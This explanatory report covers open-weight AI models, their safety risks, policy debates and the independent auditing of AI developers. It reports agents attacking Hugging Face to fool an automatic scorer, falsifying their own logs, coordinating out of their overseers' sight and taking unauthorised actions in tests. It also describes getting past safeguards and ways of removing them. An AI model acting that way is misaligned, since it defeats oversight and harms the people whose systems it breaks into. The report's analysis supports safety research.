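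Scott reads the open-weights letter alongside "Pacing the Frontier" and thinks that together they point towards a two-tier industry, in which AI spreads throughout the economy while a few companies build the most advanced systems and help to write the rules for them. The letter supports his complaint that the debate leaves corporate power unquestioned. It warns against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" and calls for wider access to compute, but does not address who should own the data centres. Microsoft organised the letter, and Amazon and Google signed it later, so it was unlikely to call for ownership of the cloud to be broken up or shared.

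### Fully open models

Some developers release everything. The best-known public example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the first version in September 2025 with its weights, training code and data recipe. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had asked for them not to be used for AI. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases its Olmo models in the same way.

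Published figures are enough to estimate how far these projects are from the frontier. Training takes about six calculations per weight for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D calculations. The table compares the results with 10²⁶ calculations, which Grok-3 had passed by February 2025, and includes one of Meta's open-weight models.

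| Model | Released | Weights | Tokens | Calculations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Apertus | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1% |

Training compute is an imperfect predictor of a model's ability. Ai2 reported that its Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to a Qwen model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Still, Apertus was roughly comparable to Llama 3, which Meta had released more than a year earlier, and neither model was at the frontier when it came out.

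The budgets are also small. The Apertus team estimated that its largest model would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $18 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. In August 2025 Ai2 received $152 million to build open models for science, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. Anthropic spent about the same total on compute and infrastructure every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's share of the grant also supports Widder and colleagues' argument, since even a fully open project depends on a company that profits when more people train models.

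Few people use fully open models. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 Hugging Face recorded 6 million monthly downloads of a small Llama model and 29,000 of an Olmo model of similar size, a ratio of about 200 to 1. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because automated systems can fetch the same model repeatedly, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

Fully open models are more useful to researchers than open-weight ones. Ai2 offers a tool that matches passages in an Olmo model's answer to documents in the model's training data, which outsiders can't do for an open-weight model. Researchers can also remove some of the data, train the model again and see what changes. This lets them study where a model's faults come from, though the same fault in a frontier model may have a different cause than in a small one.

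### Public and shared computing

Pooling resources might let public projects build larger models. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is attempting this with Project Tapestry. In its federated approach, participants train parts of a model separately and combine the results without having to share their data.

Federated training is harder than training in one place because the sites have to exchange their results over slower connections. An update for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and needs almost 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, whereas chips in the same data centre share their results every few seconds. Participants therefore have to combine their updates rarely or compress them heavily, and either can make the model learn less efficiently. Even without that loss,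 ten partners that each contributed as much compute as Apertus used would reach 6.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, fewer than Grok-3 used.

Governments are also building computers that researchers can share. Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, has about 10,750 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100 or slightly better. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which has about 5,400. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than 100 times as many as the two public machines together. The European Union has proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, less than a tenth of what Anthropic was already using.

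California's public cluster, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. Under SB 53, a group of experts is to design it and report to the legislature by January 2027, but only if the state funds the work. The same law could impose reporting duties on developers within months because the companies bear most of the cost, whereas a computing cluster needs public funding every year.

### "If open source is to win, it must go public"

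Tan and colleagues argue that governments should pay for hosting, post-training and the collection of user feedback as well as training, and that institutions accountable to the public should run the resulting models. Research grants sometimes cover the cost of training a model but rarely the cost of letting people use it. A public host could also gather and share the feedback that private copies of open models never send back, though it would need users' consent and strong privacy rules.

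They also respond to people who would rather regulate AI companies, arguing that regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access. This fairly describes SB 53, which can require a developer to report an incident but not to serve a customer.

Another objection is that governments run technology projects badly and can fall under the influence of companies. Tan and colleagues concede that the concern is valid. They point to successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, and suggest an international partnership modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. These examples show that public projects can work, but not how often they fail. None of them had to compete with private rivals that released a better product every few months.

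Public money could also help the large companies. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta would benefit if governments paid to run open models, since cheaper hosting makes its own products more attractive. The AI Now Institute would therefore attach conditions to public funding, such as open licences and public oversight. These conditions can stop a company from taking a publicly funded model private, but only public ownership of the hardware would stop a cloud provider from earning money when a public project rents its chips.

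A public model can be useful without reaching the frontier. If companies stopped publishing weights and a public project matched each new closed model 18 months later, the average price in the earlier example would be $8.13 instead of $10. That $1.87 saving is much smaller than the saving from today's open models, but a public project could provide it even if Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot all stopped publishing weights. For a bank or a hospital, the guarantee that some adequate model will remain available may be worth more than the lower price.

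## The safety risks of open release

Nobody can take downloaded weights away, so a hospital can depend on them, but a criminal can keep using them too. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a developer that publishes a model can no longer withdraw it, see how people use it, or keep its safeguards in place.

### What the developer gives up

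In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, but it couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

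The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are, notice when someone keeps asking for help with an attack, and close the account. The developer of an open model cannot see how people use it on their own machines. It may never learn that criminals are using its model, so it learns less about what to guard against in the next one.

Closed services usually filter the questions sent to a model and the answers it gives, but anyone who runs the weights can leave the filters out. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, but further training can undo that. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

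Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safeguards. If that costs $5,000 and 10,000 people download the altered copy, the cost is 50 cents per download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and ordinary users can then run the result. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such altered text models are already in circulation. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a company that retrains a model on its own harmless documents may make it more willing to answer dangerous requests.

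### The marginal-risk test

None of this shows how much harm a particular release will do, because a criminal may already have other tools that work as well. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. An analyst who follows their procedure has to:

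1. name the threat, including who would attack whom and how
2. estimate the existing risk from closed models, search engines and ordinary tools
3. identify the existing defences
4. look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk
5. judge how easily people can defend against the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open release added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same models. They considered the added risk from fake sexual images of real people considerable, because defences against them were weak. Later evidence supports their judgement about images: Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. The judgement about software flaws should be reassessed,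 because models have improved so much since 2024.

The risk an open model adds also depends on how well closed developers guard their own models. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with a serious attack and closed developers stop 95 of them. An equally capable open model would give those 95 the help they were refused. If closed developers stop only 40, the open model helps only 40 more. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of open ones, and a closed developer arguing against open release has to show that its own safeguards work.

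### Applying the test to cyberattacks

A criminal group could use an open model, with its safeguards removed, to break into a bank. The risk of a break-in is already high without open models, since skilled hackers don't need AI and people sometimes get around closed models' safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5. The bank's existing defences include installing software updates and watching its network for intruders.

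There is now good evidence that open models add some risk. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 report by an American frontier developer on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The report found that the model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer has an interest in making a Chinese competitor look dangerous, but Britain's AI Security Institute does not, and it found a similar lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

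Chinese models still trail the frontier in cybersecurity. The committee concludes that nobody can still assume they are safely six months behind, but its own example shows a lag of five months, and other estimates range from four to seven months. The bigger change is that a model five months behind the frontier can now do serious damage.

The committee also points to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that criminals use such models, but it counts as marginal risk only if the attacker could not have done the same with a closed model or older tools, which is much harder to establish.

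Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones, their developers will have six months to warn everyone and prepare. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders fix the flaws that a new closed model can find. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, and an open model catches up after g months, the share still unfixed at that point is 2^(−g/h).

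| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Unfixed after 4 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 31% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 75% | 67% |

A software company that updates its own servers might be in the first row, and a hospital with old equipment in the last. The hospital would gain very little from three more months of warning and far more from help with repairs. If it could halve its remaining flaws every three months, 31% would be unfixed after five months instead of 75%.

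The calculation also assumes that defenders can use the closed model, or learn what it found, from the first day. When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 after the US directive, only a group of approved American organisations got it. A bank in another country that waited three months for access would have had two months of warning instead of five.

### Filtering the training data

The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since further training can't restore knowledge that a model never had. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, and filtering did not harm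 their unrelated abilities.

Casper and colleagues point out several weaknesses. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. OpenAI researchers found a version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so how the filtering is done seems to matter a great deal. Filtering also works better on a whole field of science than on a general tendency such as rudeness.

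Filtering may not help much against cyberattacks. Repairing a software flaw requires much the same understanding as exploiting it, so a developer could hardly remove a model's ability to attack software without also losing its ability to repair it. Customers buy these models largely to write software.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Some researchers try to train a finished model so that its safeguards survive tampering. They often report that the safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and the sturdier methods tend to make the model worse at other tasks.

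Even a large improvement in tamper resistance might not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. To seriously hinder a criminal group, the method would have to make tampering cost almost as much as training a new model, and no one has come close to that for a frontier model. It may still be useful for preventing accidental damage by well-meaning users.

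### Testing the worst case

Ordinary safety tests measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on. For an open model, it is more useful to measure what the model could do after a capable attacker had altered it. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this by training the model to perform as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks, then comparing it with other models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its own high-risk threshold, and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology.

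This combines worst-case testing with the marginal-risk test, and it is probably the best precedent for a careful open release. But the testers could only try the alterations they thought of, and someone may find a more effective one a year later.

Few developers have reported following OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded text models of 2025. Six reports described some effort to choose training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss report covered worst-case tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may do more than they report, but customers and regulators have no way of knowing.

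### Releasing in stages

A developer can also open a model gradually. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the model's potential for misuse. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

Early access gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws, and it lets the developer stop if the tests go badly. But the developer still controls the model during these stages, so it learns little about what people will do once they can alter the model. The last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release. The model that the House committee compared with Mythos Preview was probably GLM-5.3 itself.

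Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They want a shared system in which evidence that a model is safe determines how widely its developer may release it.

### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues offer a detailed version of such a system in a framework that the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation, but only if the risk would stay acceptable after someone altered the model. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it.

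To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what abilities an attacker could extract from it. It then compares this exposure with society's capacity to withstand attacks. A model that is unacceptable now could therefore become acceptable once banks have repaired their systems. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because the developer can't rely on monitoring or account bans after release.

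These are sensible questions, but the framework attaches no scores or cut-offs to the four factors and relies on the developer's overall judgement. Two developers could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to prove either wrong. The developer may also be losing customers while it waits.

The framework deals better with a weakness in the marginal-risk test. Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can each look harmless. If ten releases each raise total risk by 5%, it rises by 63% overall. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, although no single developer is responsible for the total.

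### More people with the same power

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone use it without depending on the dominant developers' decisions, including people whom those developers would rightly refuse. Advocates of openness can't easily separate that risk from the benefit to customers.

This matters most for abilities that could cause mass harm, where even very rare misuse is unacceptable. Suppose one in a million people with access to such a model would misuse it this way in a given year. With 1,000 vetted users, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 0.1%. With a million users, it is 63%. Real attackers would need more than a model. Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open models are expensive to run and retrain, which for now limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. But this protection is temporary, because smaller models keep catching up with older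 large ones.

Openness could also make developers race harder. If followers can build on published weights, the leader's head start shrinks, leaving it less time to test each model. Dean Ball argues that open models discourage investment. If he is right, openness might instead slow the race by reducing the money spent on advancing the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) doubts that he can claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach it. So far, the leaders' spending has grown quickly alongside open models, which counts against Ball's prediction but doesn't prove that openness caused the growth.

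Defenders of openness reply that concentration is dangerous too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to a closed developer, and outsiders could not examine the models beforehand. If most hospitals and banks rely on two or three closed models, a single fault or bad decision can affect all of them. Openness only partly solves this problem. Many products can share one popular open model and its flaws, while a closed developer can repair its model for every customer at once.

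Supporters of open release also say that defenders need access, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the break-in. An organisation with a good security team benefits from a model it can adapt and run privately, but an organisation without one gets little from the weights, while its attackers may get a lot. The net effect on defence probably varies by target, and a hospital with old equipment is likely to be worse off.

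### Does restriction hide the risk?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models may move the danger instead of reducing it. If governments don't offer a supervised alternative, users will turn to unofficial channels and foreign providers, where nobody can see what they are doing. Poorer countries would suffer most. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Downloading a model may therefore be the only practical way for many countries to have one of their own.

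The argument is plausible, but none of Gomes' main evidence comes from a restriction on open weights. One example is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, less than half a percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Other smugglers surely existed, but the case shows only that some people evade controls, not that the controls made anyone less safe.

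Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face. Their number is a reason to expect enforcement to be difficult, but people published those models while it was legal.

The most relevant evidence is a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. So some employees do break workplace bans. But the survey counts organisations with at least some suspected use, not how many employees obeyed. If a ban makes 80 of 100 users stop and the other 20 hide their use, it increases the total risk only if each hidden user is more than five times as dangerous as a visible one.

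Gomes' argument also applies more to hosted models than to downloads. A person who runs a model at home is already invisible, so a ban can't hide much more. A company that rents an open model from an American host is more visible, and a ban could push it to a foreign host. Restricting hosted models might therefore reduce oversight more than restricting downloads would, though security officials worry more about downloads.

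Gomes argues more convincingly that one country can't contain weights that are already in circulation. Gomes would instead build controls into AI chips, so that the hardware could verify how much computing a training run used or whether someone had authorised a deployment. These controls could cover both open and closed models. But Nvidia and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, would have to cooperate, and chips without the controls would keep working for years.

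### Open models under the AI Act

European law gives open models a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model freely, so a company that forbids commercial use or charges for the model can lose the exemption.

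The Act's exemption for open models does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Apertus falls below the compute threshold for systemic risk, but Meta's Llama 3.1 used almost four times the threshold amount, so Meta would have to meet the full set of duties. The Act therefore regulates the most capable open models much like closed ones, while placing fewer duties on small open projects.

Regulation can't make open and closed models equally controllable. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open model only removes the official download page. Özcan and colleagues note that the code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and calls on developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning users about risks.

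Regulation also has a gap in how it covers people who alter a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so, as Gomes points out, the most dangerous changes fall far below the threshold. Someone who uses the altered model in an attack can still be prosecuted under criminal law if the police can find them.

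### The American debate over Chinese models

The US government considered much blunter measures in 2026. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Kimi K3 revived the question in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com summary of an Axios report, said that officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them, including limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that had copied American models through distillation. When the open-weights letter appeared, Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia,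 Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the speculation had alarmed the technology industry.

The Entity List would have been a poor tool for this purpose because it mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu is on the list, and its weights are still freely available.

Two essays in the online journal Just Security opposed a ban on Chinese AI models. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, called for mandatory safety testing of every model, regardless of origin. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argued that the government still could not ignore the danger to national security. Once a model's weights are published, a government laboratory can download them and test the model even if its Chinese developer refuses to cooperate, but attackers can download them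 too.

The White House chose a narrower approach for American models. The voluntary testing framework it showed developers on August 4 covered closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities and left out American open-weight models, at least at first, Xinhua reported. Leaving them out spares open developers a delay, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

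AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from November 20, says officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. They were discussing a rule that would require American companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, to say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would make use more visible, which answers part of Gomes' objection, but the House committee warns that people can adapt and rename a model until its origin is hard to trace.

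*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress to limit the government's own use of Chinese models, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and cover models from ten named Chinese companies, as well as models derived from them through retraining, merging or distillation. Casper and colleagues explain that researchers can test whether two models are related, but existing methods work poorly on merged and distilled models, so contractors and officials might not be able to tell which products the ban covers.

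All these measures concern Americans who use Chinese models openly. They could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk that a hidden flaw ends up in a government system. They would do almost nothing to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

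## Independent auditing of AI developers

Anyone who doubts a developer's description of an open-weight model can download the model, remove its safeguards, study its internal activity and publish the results without asking permission. Outsiders can examine a closed model that closely only if the developer agrees. But published weights don't show how the company uses its models internally, what its staff warned about or who approved a release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never released, so outsiders could not have learned that it existed by examining open models.

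*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for examining closed developers from the inside. Auditors would verify what a company says about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against a standard. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably get more work under the plan. But the paper also criticizes their field, saying that most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user and that public reports often leave out the methods.

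### What an auditor does

An audit checks a developer's claims, for example that its new model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, and that engineers can't switch off the safeguards without a senior manager's approval. At present the developer usually chooses the auditor and negotiates a confidential contract that lists the claims to be checked, the systems and records the auditor may examine, and what each side may publish. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could also insist on an audit.

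The auditor writes down its tests and pass marks before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. To test the first claim, it uses questions the developer has never seen, because the developer could train the model to pass familiar ones. It also tests a version without safeguards to find out how much the results depend on them. Testing the model can't check the second claim, so the auditor also has to read approval records, interview engineers, and look for times when somebody switched off a safeguard without approval. Finally, it has to confirm that customers are getting the same model it tested.

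The developer can correct factual errors in the draft report, but the auditor decides what to conclude. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state what the auditor examined, what it could not examine, how confident it is, and why. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

Under the plan, the conclusions would also have to expire when the developer changed something they depended on, such as the model version or its filters. An auditor would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and monitor the live service continuously. Without these updates, a six-month audit of one model could easily end after its successor came out.

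### Four levels of assurance

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The dates in the table are estimates from January 2026, and the last two depend on large investments in the necessary technology.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
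| AAL-2 | Several months | Partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Weights, training data, internal communications, continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, compromised monitoring tools | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on chips, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

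The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results but assumes the company is not actively deceiving it, whereas AAL-3 is designed to catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could support an agreement between countries that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. The leading developers take in that much in minutes, so they have little reason to object to the price. But a $1 million audit would cost a developer with $10 million in sales a tenth of its revenue, which is a good reason to reserve the higher levels for the largest companies.

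### Why examine the whole company

An audit of one model can be accurate and still miss serious risks elsewhere in the company. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. Twelve days later, OpenAI's agents set up the message board they used to plan the attack on Hugging Face. Some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most ran on the unreleased research model. Even a good evaluation of the released model could not have covered the company's most dangerous activity that summer.

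The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. After the break-in, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An auditor who tested only the customer version would have badly underestimated the danger in the laboratory.

Brundage and colleagues describe two more mistakes of this kind. Combining safe parts may produce an unsafe system, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat is given tools and a long task. A company may also protect its public service well but guard its model weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. An auditor therefore has to examine the company's models, its computing hardware and the people who make decisions about both.

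### What access lets an auditor find

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the main case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

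A simple calculation shows one weakness of black-box testing. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n random requests reveal no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in n random requests falls to 5% when the failure rate is roughly 3/n. An auditor who sends 10,000 random requests and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. If customers send a billion requests a day, that still allows about 300,000 failures. Attackers also choose their requests carefully, so the failure rate they achieve could be much higher.

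Auditors who can see only a model's answers have to guess which requests might make it fail. With access to its weights, they can calculate which changes to a request push the model towards a forbidden answer. They can also retrain it briefly to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show.

To answer some questions, auditors also need earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on what models learn to prefer during training. In that study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. They taught each version that its automatic grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions did what the grader favored more often. Outsiders with only the finished model could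 not have seen that change.

Developers have good reason to be careful with access, since a thief who copied the weights from an auditor could keep them forever. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, or on locked-down computers that let them run tests without copying anything. These precautions protect secrets but leave the developer in control of the auditors' working environment.

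### Six days at OpenAI

METR proposed outside investigations of serious incidents a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to one the next day, July 29. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

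The two sides agreed on seven questions about how and why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI asked for the one about whether the test's design had contributed. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had thought they were looking for the answers to a test. Some agents had also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and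 about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Auditors who rely on such records will have to check them for tampering.

The investigation improved as OpenAI gave the investigators more access. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader one, about 1,300 transcripts in all. They then chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The transcripts themselves covered a little over 90% of it, because most were missing small parts. The investigators could not have made this check if OpenAI had held them to the two days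 it first offered.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Agents running on the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model that did most of the damage.

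OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. But they admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again influenced their judgements while they edited the report. They stand by their conclusions, but any evaluator who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure.

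On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which discloses that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. This is the most serious evidence about how the company was managed, and it fell outside the investigators' seven questions. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and why nobody acted sooner.

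### What developers changed

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in every training run and test that involves tools. If an alert is in the most severe category, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company presented these changes as its response to the break-in, and outsiders can't tell whether the investigation influenced them. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. METR reported in March that a similar exercise at Anthropic had also revealed several.

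Earlier work by the two government institutes shows more clearly how findings lead to fixes. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes how the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use a computer for its customer. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using internal versions of the system with some protections switched off. OpenAI wanted to repair these narrow technical faults, but a finding that executives had ignored a warning would be harder to act on and much more embarrassing to publish.

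Evaluators can also create risks. In August 2026, a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, drew attention to AISI's disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken two unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, engaging with real accounts and services outside the test. Auditors who test dangerous abilities therefore need secure systems, and someone has to check those systems too.

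### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In financial auditing, the company being audited pays the auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients.

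Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors. It would develop auditing standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke auditors' accreditation. They also want to limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. Financial auditors often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as a warning sign. There are few frontier developers, and an AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each. Auditors could reduce their dependence by taking other work, but many people qualified to audit AI developers already own shares in AI companies.

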